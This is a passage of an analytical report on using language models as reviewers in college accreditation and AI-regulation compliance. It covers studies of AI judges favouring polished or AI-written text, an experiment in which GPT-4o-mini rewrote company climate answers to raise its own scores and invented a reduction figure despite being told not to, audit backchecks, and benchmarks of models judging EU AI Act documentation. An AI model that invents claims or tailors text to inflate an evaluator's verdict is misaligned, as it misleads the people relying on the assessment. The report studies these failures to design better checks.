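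The gap between the AI reviewers' scores for AI-written and human-written plans was largest for clarity and structure, where they gave AI-written plans almost full marks and human-written ones 3.75. It was smallest for whether the methods suited the scientific question. This suggests that an accreditor should worry most about criteria that require a clear plan or a coherent process, because a reviewer can easily mistake a well-structured document for evidence that the college itself is well structured.

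Liu and colleagues call the gap a pro-AI bias, but the AI-written plans may have fit the rubric better, for example by listing more tools and contingencies, and the scientists may have given less credit for this. The scientists often disagreed with one another, so their average is also an imperfect standard. Still, they complained about unrealistic timelines and irrelevant methods in plans they took to be AI-written. Even if the gap isn't called a bias, a reviewer is flawed if it rewards a long list of tools without considering whether they are useful.

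The study is small, and the plans were short and described future work, whereas a self-study describes what has already happened and comes with records. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such records can help. The researchers had eleven models write cover letters for 500 applications, 50 for each of ten jobs, and had nine of those models score the letters from 1 to 10. AI wrote all the letters, so the experiment measured the effect of choosing one writing tool over another.

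When the evaluators saw only the letter, letters written by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest, at 0.45 points above average, and those written by a small model that runs on a laptop scored lowest, at 0.53 points below. When the evaluators also saw the candidate's CV, the largest average advantage fell to 0.12 points. By comparison, from the CV alone, the evaluators scored well-matched candidates 2.25 points higher than moderately matched ones. In the worst case, the choice of writing tool put 1.8 out of 25 well-matched candidates behind weaker ones.

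The minutes and employment figures in a college's file might limit the influence of its narrative, as the CVs did here. But one evaluator, DeepSeek V3.2, became more sensitive to the writing tool once it had the CV, so an accreditor would need to test its own model. The two small models that applicants could run for free still ranked lowest when the CV was included. A poor college that drafts with a free model may be at a disadvantage against a richer one, even if both use AI.

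### How many points can rewriting add?

The studies above compare different writers. *Judging It, Washing It* (Chuang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of tailoring itself, because it compares scores for the same companies' answers before and after a rewrite. The answers are about emissions targets and come from CDP, an organisation that collects climate reports and publishes an "A-List" of the best companies. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 5. It was then told to rewrite the answers of 100 companies that were not on the A-List to make each company seem greener, and it scored the new versions.

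The rewriting model worked under three sets of limits. In the strictest, it had to keep the original length and could not present plans as achievements. In the second, it could write more but still had to keep to the facts. In the third, it could write anything. The last two columns below show how far these companies' scores were from those of the A-List companies, where 0 means that the two sets of scores had the same distribution. The last column uses a different method, in which the model compared answers two at a time.

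| Version | Average score (1 to 5) | Gap to the A-List, scores | Gap to the A-List, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.96 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Same facts, same length | 3.20 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Same facts, any length | 3.52 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| No limits | 3.59 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

A small average gain from rewriting can matter a great deal when most scores are close together. Chuang and colleagues consider their judge quite robust because rewriting with the same facts and length added only 0.24 points. The judge seems less robust when that gain is compared with the gap between ordinary companies and the A-List. The 0.24 points removed about a third of the gap, and over four fifths of it disappeared when the model could also write more.

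One company had written, in poor English, that it aimed to use 25% less refrigeration gas. The longer version added that the company was "implementing advanced energy-efficient technologies". In the version without limits, the model made up a claim that the company had already achieved a 10% reduction. An AI reviewer with only the text couldn't be expected to know that the 10% was false, but it could notice, as a careful assessor would, that the sentence about technologies doesn't name any.

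The rewriting model sometimes invented figures even when told not to, so the gain in the middle rows may not be entirely due to style. A college that asks a chatbot to "strengthen" a paragraph runs the same risk and would need to check every added claim. Some rewritten answers also became harder for a person to follow because the model replaced clear statements with buzzwords.

The weakest answers gained the most, up to about two points, while most rewritten answers levelled off at a score of around 4. When rewriting brings weak files up to the same score as strong ones, an accreditor can't separate them with any pass mark. If rewriting raised every score by the same amount, the accreditor could cancel the gain by raising the pass mark, but this would be unfair to anyone who had not rewritten.

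GPT-4o-mini is an old and small model, and it acted as both writer and judge, which may have increased the gain. Newer judges might be less swayed by the buzzwords. But the writer rewrote each company's answer only once, without feedback from the judge, so a college that redrafted twenty times might gain more.

No one seems to have published a study that runs this test on an accreditation or audit file, though it would not be difficult. Green and colleagues' weak report on the invented Survival Studies degree would be a good starting point, because its faults are known. A researcher could have a model polish the report without adding any facts, then check whether it still loses marks for the missing table and the vague improvement plan. Until someone does this, the evidence is enough to justify concern about tailoring in accreditation, but not to estimate how many false passes it causes.

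Research on climate reports and job applications suggests what could happen if every college tailored its documents to an AI reviewer. *Discourse vs emissions* (Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq, 2025) used language models to analyse the climate reports of 828 companies listed in the United States. The reports were so similar in style that the researchers suspected imitation, and a report's tone was a poor guide to whether the company had set numerical targets. Pagan and colleagues cite Galdin and Silbert's study of Freelancer.com, which found that the spread of AI-written applications led employers to hire high-ability workers 19% less often. A strong college could suffer in the same way if its careful self-study came to look like every other college's.

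### Invented and mass-produced evidence

Software can also produce compliance documents for many organisations at once. In 2026, a writer using the name DeepDelver published a Substack post accusing Delve, a start-up that helps companies comply with security and privacy rules, of providing fake evidence. According to the post, Delve told customers that they complied with regulations even though it had skipped important requirements and generated reports automatically.

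Delve denied this. According to AIChief's *Delve under fire for fake compliance customer deception*, citing TechCrunch, the company said it gives customers templates for documenting their processes, as other compliance platforms do, and that "draft templates are not the same as 'pre-filled evidence'". It also said customers can choose their own auditor or one from its network of independent, accredited firms. DeepDelver dismissed the reply as lazy and clumsy.

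Delve's chief operating officer later confirmed that the company had "parted ways" with Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it, according to *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator*, a TechCrunch article reposted by the Mexican university UDLAP. The split does not show that the accusations against Delve are true, and they should be treated as allegations.

The argument over templates applies to accreditation, whatever the truth about Delve. A blank form for minutes helps a school remember to record who attended. A form that already contains three employers' names and comments is false evidence unless those people came and made those comments. Policies are harder to classify, because three hundred schools can reasonably adopt the same advisory committee policy, but the shared text shows very little about any of them.

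An AI reviewer that judges one file at a time would not detect that three hundred schools had submitted the same minutes. An accreditor could easily have software compare the files. The software should mainly compare records of events, because two schools may have good reasons to copy a policy but are unlikely to have had the same conversation with employers.

Comparing files would catch only careless forgery, so an accreditor also needs to make forgery not worth the risk. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds checks and penalties to the standard model. In its example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or report false assets at a cost of 0.2. Getting the loan is worth 1 and being caught is worth −1, so a cheat who is caught ends up 2 worse off than one who succeeds. If the lender catches 5% of false reports, lying costs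 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, less than the credential, so the applicant lies. If it catches 40%, the average cost of lying rises to 0.2 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential instead.

Suppose that in the accreditation example passing is still worth 20, invented evidence costs 1 per point, and a college caught forging fails and also suffers a penalty worth 40. Being caught leaves it 60 worse off than passing. If the accreditor catches one forger in ten, the expected loss is 6, so a college would spend at most 14 on forgery, and the lowest quality that passes rises from 50 to 56. If the accreditor catches one in three, the expected loss is 20 and forgery is never worthwhile.

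Ebrahimi and Franceschetti warn against checking very rarely and punishing very severely, which an accreditor might choose because in this model a college responds only to the frequency of checks multiplied by the severity of the penalty. Checks sometimes accuse honest people. A decision-maker that doesn't bear the harm of those mistakes will prefer severe penalties and few checks, while one that cared about everyone's welfare would prefer milder penalties and more checks. For example, a school that loses its accreditation over a clerical error in its minutes suffers far more than the accreditor does.

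Checks also don't catch tailoring that contains no false statements. If a visitor phones the bakery owner and she confirms that she attended the meeting, the minutes are accurate, even if the paragraph above them is flattering.

### Is this any different from writing for people?

A college might reasonably object that it is supposed to write for the reviewer. An accreditor publishes criteria so that colleges will meet them and show it, and a self-study that ignored the standard's wording would waste everyone's time. Good writing influenced reviewers long before language models existed. ABET reminds colleges in its slides that the evaluator will form an opinion from the self-study before the visit. The legal judgments that the language models wrote at first impressed even the Polish examining committee.

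This is a good defence of clear presentation and of echoing the standard where the records support it, but a weaker defence of testing drafts on a model and revising them. A college can't show twenty drafts to the visiting team and submit the one the team likes best. It can hire a former evaluator to comment on a draft, but that will cost more than a chatbot, and the evaluator may not share the visiting team's tastes. A single AI reviewer applies the same preferences at every college, so wording that works for one college may work for all of them.

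The evidence so far also suggests that polished prose sways human reviewers less than AI reviewers. In Liu and colleagues' study of research plans, scientists gave human-written and AI-written plans the same average score, while both AI reviewers scored the AI-written plans about a point higher. However, the study covered only eight projects, and people have weaknesses that a model lacks, such as being open to bribes.

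An accreditor could keep its model and instructions secret, but Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy works for long, because details leak and outsiders can learn a rule by observing its decisions. Secrecy is also unfair to honest colleges, which deserve to know how the accreditor will judge them. And if models generally tend to favor AI-written text, as Żatuchin's analysis suggests, a college can tailor its self-study without knowing the accreditor's model or instructions.

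A better response is to give the narrative less weight. The AI reviewer could judge the minutes, attendance lists and employment figures first, and use the self-study only to find them. The shrinking preferences in Pagan and colleagues' experiment suggest that this would help. The drawback is that honest narratives contain useful information that records leave out. A school whose committee argues for hours but keeps four-line minutes would find it harder to pass, because it depends on its self-study to explain what the committee did.

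## What has to be checked outside the documents, and by whom?

Weighing records more heavily than the narrative helps only if the records are true and complete. A school's minutes, attendance lists and employment figures all come from the school, so an AI reviewer could read every page correctly and still be wrong about whether the bakery owner came to the meeting.

### Why documents and practice drift apart

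Documents can mislead even when nobody is dishonest. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many of their policies, departments and job titles because outsiders expect them to. General rules often fit daily work badly, and close inspection would document the mismatch. Organisations therefore let the official structure and the actual work differ, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

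Staff who work around an unsuitable rule don't regard doing so as fraud, and their workarounds may keep the institution running. For example, the head of a baking programme might phone three employers whenever she changes a course and treat the annual committee meeting as a formality. The minutes would then describe the meeting, while the calls, which were the real consultation, would leave no record.

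Meyer and Rowan also observed that organisations in the same industry tend to have similar formal structures but can differ greatly in practice. If so, policies are least useful to an accreditor when it has to tell a good college from a bad one. Outsiders often prefer not to inspect an organisation closely, because doing so implies that they doubt its competence or good faith.

Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that political demands for accountability had spread audits from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment, and that people expected more of these audits than they could deliver. In a 1994 paper, Power described auditors who inspect an organisation's system for monitoring itself instead of what the organisation does. Such an auditor might have passed Hamrick School, which had a policy for verifying instructors' experience but no evidence of using it. AI reviewers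 could make this kind of audit cheap enough to use everywhere.

Maltby (2007), in *There is no such thing as audit society*, objected that Power's 1994 paper leaves out the people who would benefit from audits that work, such as employees and creditors who might have cut their losses with an earlier warning. Some audits do uncover real dangers, as in 1997, when Ernst & Young reported lethal hazards for workers at a Nike factory in Vietnam. Power has since softened the criticism, accepting in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021) that auditing does not inherently subvert an organisation's values and may enhance them.

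Research on hospitals gives Maltby some support. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (2021), a systematic review, identified 15 studies that found accreditation had positive effects on patients' clinical outcomes, five that found no such effect, and none that found overall harm. This doesn't prove that accreditation caused the improvement, because better hospitals may find it easier to comply. Hospital accreditors also do much more than read documents.

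### Checks that reach practice

The Joint Commission combines document review with observation and interviews. When its surveyors arrive, they ask for a list of current inpatients with their rooms and diagnoses so they can choose whose care to examine. Their main method is the tracer, in which they follow a patient's care through the hospital and compare the records with what staff do and say. They interview patients, staff and visitors privately unless the person asks otherwise, and they sometimes return at night or at weekends. If a nurse can't explain a procedure that the records describe as routine, the surveyors have a reason to doubt the records.

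People also behave differently when they are being watched. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted while Joint Commission surveyors were in the hospital with patients admitted in the weeks before or after. Within 30 days, 7.03% of the first group and 7.21% of the second had died, according to Healthcare Dive. In major teaching hospitals the figures were 5.93% and 6.41%. Miller's *Under Scrutiny* reports that the improvement did not seem to come from the things surveyors focus on, such as infections, and the researchers suggest that staff were generally more vigilant. Surveyors may therefore see a slightly better hospital than patients usually get. Unlike rewriting a self-study, though, this response to being assessed may have saved lives.

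Improvements that a hospital makes to prepare for a visit may not last. *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* (2015) followed one hospital whose performance climbed before its accreditation survey and dropped immediately afterwards. After the survey, the trend worsened significantly on 48% of the measures and improved on 4%. This is a good reason to arrive unannounced, but the best direct test, *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and Jensen, 2017), randomly assigned Danish hospitals to announced or unannounced visits and found no difference in how well they met performance indicators.

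Australia nevertheless requires short-notice assessments at all its hospitals, following a trial in 2017. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety* (2026), a plan for a study of the policy, reports that the notice may be as little as 48 hours and notes that the Danish trial did not examine safety culture. For now, short notice seems worthwhile because it leaves less time to stage a performance or write missing meeting minutes, though it may not find more faults.

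Staff may behave differently when they know they are being assessed, so assessors can conceal who they are. *Unannounced standardized patients* (Zabar, Hanley and colleagues, 2014) describes trained people who pose as patients and record whether medical assistants follow safe practices, how easy the clinic is to navigate and how the doctor treats them. An accreditor of vocational schools could similarly have someone pose as an applicant and ask how many graduates find work. The method suits services that anyone can use, but it wouldn't work for a college's governing board, because an assessor can't pose as a member.

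Records taken directly from an institution's systems are harder to embellish than a narrative. The Joint Commission has hospitals report performance measures, some of which come from electronic patient records, and it can ask for official reports by licensing bodies and other outside examiners. Hospitals choose many of the measures themselves, though the measures must target risky and problem-prone areas. It would be safer for the accreditor to choose the measures and extract the data. An AI reviewer could help, since it can read a system log as easily as a self-study. Payroll records, for instance, might show which of Hamrick School's two conflicting employment rates was right, but the accreditor would first need legal access to them.

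The Joint Commission also has an unusually broad rule against false evidence. It defines falsification as fabricating any information, in whole or in part, "through commission or omission", and this includes redrafting, reformatting or deleting the content of documents. A hospital may add explanations if it labels and dates them and attaches the originals. Read literally, the rule would forbid a hospital from using a chatbot to polish old minutes before submitting them, even if the facts stayed the same. College accreditors could adopt a similar rule that lets a college polish its self-study but requires it to submit its records unaltered. This would also make it easier to prove that a college had invented evidence.

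Insiders often know about false evidence before any assessor does. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission must tell staff that they can report safety or quality concerns to it, and may not punish anyone who does. India's accreditor, NAAC, plans to send questions to randomly chosen strangers, but a clerk asked by her boss to write minutes for a meeting that never happened would be a much better source.

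### When Gujarat checked its auditors

Outside checks can also fail if the people who make them have no reason to report what they find. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories had to hire private auditors, who were supposed to measure emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But the factories chose the auditors and paid them, on average, about 24,000 rupees per audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

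Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half the plants for the new system, and the rest kept the old one. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
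- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. These visits were called backchecks.
- In the second year, the auditors whose figures were closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges repeat measurements at plants in both groups. The figures below follow from their estimates for all pollutants.

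| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the legal limit, according to backchecks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings above the legal limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system removed about four fifths of the false reports of compliance. Firms that worked under both systems reported more pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining it.

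Under the old system, the gap was wider than average for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Auditors reported that 7% of plants were above the limit, while backchecks showed that 59% were. At least 52 of every 59 violations therefore went unreported, a false-pass rate of at least 88%. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but backchecks showed only 19% in that range.

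Plants that expected honest reports also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. The share of readings within the limit did not rise significantly, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise when the bonus started.

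Backchecks are the easiest part for an accreditor to copy for an AI reviewer. The accreditor could send people to check a random fifth of the reviewer's verdicts, including passes, without telling the college under review in advance which verdicts they will check. The checkers should have no stake in the result, like the engineering colleges, which never worked as auditors of these plants.

The accreditor should also choose and pay for the AI reviewer. Otherwise, colleges might pick the most lenient tool, as a factory could look for a lenient auditor. In the Ontario experiment with four AI tools, College C would have preferred Copilot to the stricter ChatGPT.

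Paying for accuracy doesn't apply directly to a model, because money is not an incentive for it. An accreditor could still tie the supplier's payment to the results of the backchecks, or use those results to choose between models.

The experiment also worked because the auditors could find out the truth by taking a measurement, and the new system gave them the reason they had lacked to take it and report it honestly. An AI reviewer with only the file can't take the measurement, however good its incentives are. Even a perfect reader of the old system's reports would have passed 93% of the plants on particulates. Comparing many reports might have revealed that most readings were suspiciously close to the limit. That would have been an excellent reason to send inspectors, but it would not have shown which plants were breaking the law.

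### How many claims to check

Power called it impossible to imagine "a society where nothing is trusted and everything checked", according to Times Higher Education's *In checking, we trust*. Fortunately, an assessor can learn a lot from a small random sample. If a share *p* of the claims in a file are false and an assessor checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false claim is

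1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If one claim in ten is false, checking 22 claims will find at least one false claim about 90% of the time (1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.902).

| Share of claims that are false | Chance that 22 checks find one | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 11 |
| 10% | 90% | 22 |
| 5% | 68% | 45 |
| 1% | 20% | 230 |

The formula assumes a long file. In a file with only 100 claims, 10 of them false, the chance rises slightly, to 93%. The number of checks matters much more than the share of the file they cover, so a large college needs only slightly more checks than a small one.

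If an assessor can settle each claim with a 15-minute phone call, 22 checks take five and a half hours. That is less than a tenth of the estimated 62 hours each member of the Ontario panel spends reading, so the checks seem worth the time, especially if an AI reviewer takes over some of the reading.

The calculation also assumes that a check always exposes a false claim. A check fails if an employer, as a favour to the school, confirms a meeting that never happened. If checks expose only half the false claims they reach, 22 checks have a 68% chance of exposing at least one, the same as if only 5% of the claims were false and every check worked. Assessors should therefore prefer sources with no reason to protect the school, and should look up each source's phone number themselves instead of taking it from the file.

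The accreditor must also choose the sample, and only after the school has submitted its file. *Assessor Experiences in CMMC Level 2 Certification Assessments* (Heuchert and Hastings, 2026) cites earlier research in which cybersecurity assessors often chose evidence by judgment and perceived risk instead of a standard method. The US Defense Department now requires many contractors to have these outside assessments, because the contractors' own declarations gave it too little assurance. Choosing evidence by judgment can help an assessor follow up a suspicion, but the formula doesn't apply to a sample chosen that way. An accreditor can do both, with 22 random checks and a few more wherever the file looks odd.

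Random checks are poor at finding a single important lie. If a file makes 200 claims and only one is false, 22 random checks have an 11% chance of including it. An accreditor should therefore always check the claims that matter most to students or patients, such as whether a surgeon has a licence.

### Should assessors see the AI reviewer's verdict?

If people have to make phone calls and visits, an AI reviewer could do more of the reading. But the Ontario service that audits colleges has decided against giving AI to its auditors. In INQAAHE's 2026 slides, it says that auditors would constantly have to check for facts the AI had invented, and that preparing the files takes a lot of staff time. It also fears that auditors would not scrutinise the AI's results or fully carry out their own role.

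The last of these raises over-reliance as a concern but does not measure it. A simple model shows how over-reliance could make a review worse even when the AI reviewer is useful. Suppose a person working alone catches 80% of unmet criteria, the AI reviewer catches 60%, their mistakes are independent, and the person always accepts a correct objection from the AI.

| How the person works | Unmet criteria caught |
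|---|---|
| Without AI | 80% |
| Reaches a verdict, then considers the AI's objections | 92% |
| Sees the AI's verdicts first and accepts half its passes without checking | 76% |
| Accepts all the AI's passes without checking | 60% |

In the second row, a failure goes unnoticed only if both the AI and the person miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of the time. In the third, the AI wrongly passes 40% of unmet criteria, and the person properly checks only half of those. The person misses all of the unchecked half and a fifth of the checked half, so 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 24% of all unmet criteria go unnoticed. In this example, AI does harm once the person accepts more than about three in eight of its passes without checking. Busy assessors could easily do that, since saving time is the reason for using AI.

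The case for a second reader depends on the person recording a verdict before the AI reviewer responds. The AI reviewer may then raise objections but can't turn a fail into a pass. The Ontario service seems open to something like this, since its slides list confirming evidence, when questions arise, as one of the successful uses of AI.

The Ontario trial suggests the gain from using an AI reviewer as a second reader could be small. The AI did not fail any requirement the human panel had passed, so it would not have led the panel to any new failures. Its remark that the employer committees' minutes lacked specifics might have helped more. If the panel had seen that remark before its interviews, it could have asked a committee member for an example of advice the college had followed.

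This suggests that an AI reviewer would be more useful before a visit if it wrote questions instead of verdicts. It could list conflicting figures, missing dates and claims without evidence for people to investigate. A list of questions gives assessors fewer conclusions to defer to, although they may still overlook problems that are not on it. Random checks would help catch those problems because they don't depend on what the AI noticed.

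An accreditor should be more careful about using AI to advise the colleges it judges. The Ontario service already uses AI to help colleges build their self-studies. The US defence programme forbids assessors from advising the contractors they assess, because doing so could compromise their impartiality. An accreditor's AI tool raises the same concern if it suggests changes to a self-study and then judges the result, since it would probably rate its own suggestions favourably.

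### A test before use

Before relying on an AI reviewer, an accreditor can test it by planting known defects in copies of real files, with the colleges' permission. The defects should resemble those that have led to real adverse decisions, and the altered pages should be as well written as the rest. For the employer rule, the defects might include the following.

| Planted defect | Can a careful reader find it in the file? |
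|---|---|
| The attendance list names two employers instead of three | Yes |
| The policy is there, but the minutes are missing | Yes |
| The self-study and an appendix give different meeting dates | Yes, if the search returns both |
| The minutes are flawless, but the meeting never happened | No |

The test should include the last kind of defect even though the AI reviewer will almost certainly miss it. The accreditor can then see which criteria need a phone call or a visit, and won't mistake a high score on the other defects for proof that the reviewer can detect forgery.

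The accreditor should report false passes separately from wrong fails, and should give a separate false-pass rate for defects that are visible in the file. The test also has to include enough of these defects to estimate that rate precisely. If the reviewer misses three of 60 visible defects, its false-pass rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%. Before it sees the results, the accreditor should decide what rate it will accept.

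The accreditor should run each file through the AI reviewer several times and count how many defects it misses in at least one run. Repeated runs can't make up for testing too few defects. The accreditor should also give the same files to several models and to human assessors who don't know where the defects are. Without the human results, nobody can tell whether a 5% false-pass rate is worse than current practice. If half the assessors see the AI's verdicts, the test will also measure how much assessors over-rely on them.

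A good result applies only to the version of the system that the accreditor tested. If the accreditor changes the model, the instructions or the document search, it should repeat the test.

Once the AI reviewer is in use, a college that receives a "not met" verdict should see the passages behind it and have time to reply. Someone who has not seen the AI's verdict should then judge the evidence. Appeals will correct many wrong fails but almost no false passes, so the accreditor needs to keep having people recheck a random sample of passes, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. If they find many more false passes than expected from the test, the accreditor should return the affected criteria to human assessors until it knows why.

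## How well do language models judge AI systems against written safety standards?

AI developers now have to meet written standards too, and they write much of the evidence themselves. A regulator that gives their documents to an AI reviewer faces the same difficulty as a college accreditor, because a developer can describe a safety test well without having run it well. But a regulator can also ask the developer's AI system thousands of questions and judge its answers, which no accreditor can do with a college. An AI reviewer that judges documents well may not judge behaviour well.

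### Which standards apply in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act places its most demanding duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. They must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs, let people oversee the system, and make it accurate and secure. They must also assess whether the system complies before they sell it in the EU.

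These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. For AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

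The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

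Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains one of the code's commitments. A developer must assign four responsibilities for risk (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. An AI reviewer could easily check whether a document assigns the four responsibilities, but could not tell from it whether the person responsible for oversight has ever stopped a release. The phrase "healthy risk culture" is also as vague as a "meaningful review" by employers.

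The code also requires a safety framework, a developer's policy for identifying and limiting severe risks from its models. California requires large developers to publish one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that a developer there can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation.

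### Ten models and six legal experts

In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models judge documents against the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Real compliance files are rarely public, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented systems. The systems covered eight uses, including exam proctoring, emergency dispatch and credit scoring.

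Each excerpt covered one of five articles of the Act. The model first planned whether and how the system would break that article, then wrote the excerpt as if a provider were trying to show compliance. Marino and colleagues steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards violations. Short prompts had produced violations that were too obvious, so the researchers refined the instructions with some of the legal experts who later scored the excerpts.

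Six qualified lawyers, law graduates and law students rated the probability that the system complied from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), with three of them scoring each excerpt. Of their 360 scores, 141 were 1 or 2 and 154 were 4 or 5. This balance makes the test much more informative than the Ontario college trial, where the human panel judged nearly every requirement met.

The experts' agreement with each other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651. The formula is

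alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 0.651 means that the experts disagreed about 35% as much as expected by chance, which is roughly how much they would have disagreed if all the scores had been shuffled among the excerpts. Marino and colleagues call this moderate agreement, too low for strong conclusions.

Much of the disagreement came from two people, one who scored far more harshly than the rest and one who scored far more generously. Without them, alpha would have been about 0.79. Marino and colleagues were right to keep both people's scores, because dropping people after seeing the results would have made the standard look more reliable than it was. The largest disagreement was over a credit-scoring system's risk management, which one expert scored 1 and the other two scored 5.

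Ten language models then scored the same excerpts, with the text of the relevant article and similar instructions. The table compares each model's scores with the median of the three experts' scores, using a weighted kappa in which a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point one. The last two columns, calculated from the published averages, show the total points by which a model's scores were above or below the experts' median across all 120 excerpts.

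| Model | Weighted kappa | Total points too high | Total points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 14 | 41 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 23 | 31 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 43 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 61 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 27 | 45 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 65 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 31 | 44 |
| o3 | 0.723 | 28 | 51 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 57 | 26 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 91 | 2 |

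Gemini 2.5 Pro scored within one point of the experts' median on 113 of the 120 excerpts, and when it was wrong it was usually too harsh. o3 mini tended to be too lenient, scoring above the median on 54.2% of excerpts and below it on only 1.7%.

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the experts almost equally well as measured by kappa, which does not show the direction of errors. Nearly all of GPT-4o's errors favoured the provider, while Claude's more often went against it. Claude is therefore the better choice for a regulator that worries most about false passes, even though its kappa is slightly lower.

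Marino and colleagues tried to correct GPT-4o's leniency by asking it to be "harsh" and "critical". Its average score moved closer to the experts', but it did worse on the three other measures: kappa, average error, and how well it ranked the excerpts. The instruction apparently lowered some scores that had been right. Adjusting the scores afterwards might work better, because GPT-4o ranked the excerpts about as well as GPT-5 without the instruction. A regulator could require a higher score for a pass, provided the model was equally lenient on real files.

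The kappa of 0.863 and the alpha of 0.651 do not show that Gemini was more reliable than the experts. They are different statistics, and the models had an easier target, because taking the median of three experts' scores removes much of any one expert's harshness or generosity. A fairer comparison would test each expert against the median of the other two. These figures also don't give a false-pass rate, because the experts estimated probabilities and did not give pass or fail verdicts.

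### How far do these results carry over to real assessments?

The excerpts describe systems that don't exist, so the test covers only whether the documentation conforms. A real provider might describe careful human oversight while its staff approve every output without reading it. Marino and colleagues also gave the models the right article and a short excerpt about it, so the models didn't have to search a long file for evidence, a step where AI reviewers often go wrong.

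The models also could not ask questions, though compliance professionals told Marino and colleagues that real assessments often involve long exchanges between lawyers, engineers and regulators. The models had only the material they were given, while the experts could look things up. No court had yet interpreted the law the experts were applying, and its technical standards were unfinished. The scores reflect the law as it stood in September 2025, before the amendment.

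All ten models date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may do better. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested some newer systems on 110 questions about the Act. GPT-5.5, using a simple search of the Act's text, met every marking criterion on 89% of the questions. It also scored 89% in a harder version, where the question came after a long conversation and the user then suggested that the answer might contain invented facts. This is encouraging, because a developer's lawyers will also dispute a model's answers.

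However, explaining a law is easier than deciding whether a file complies with it. One question described a contractor that runs a region's gas supply, adapts a vendor's AI system and puts it into service there under its own brand. The contractor has duties both as a provider and as a user of the system. In 39 of 48 judgments across all the assistants, the marker found that the answer left out part of this. An AI reviewer that made the same mistake would check the contractor against too few criteria, and could pass it even if it judged each of those criteria correctly.

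*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, April 2026) found much weaker agreement between models and people. Five open-weight models compared pairs of public documents on AI safety under 15 headings, such as security and transparency. They scored how similar the documents were, from 0 to 5, not how good either one was. Three AI safety researchers scored two of the pairs, both comparing the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda with a White House document. The models' scores differed from the researchers' by between 1 and 2 points on average.

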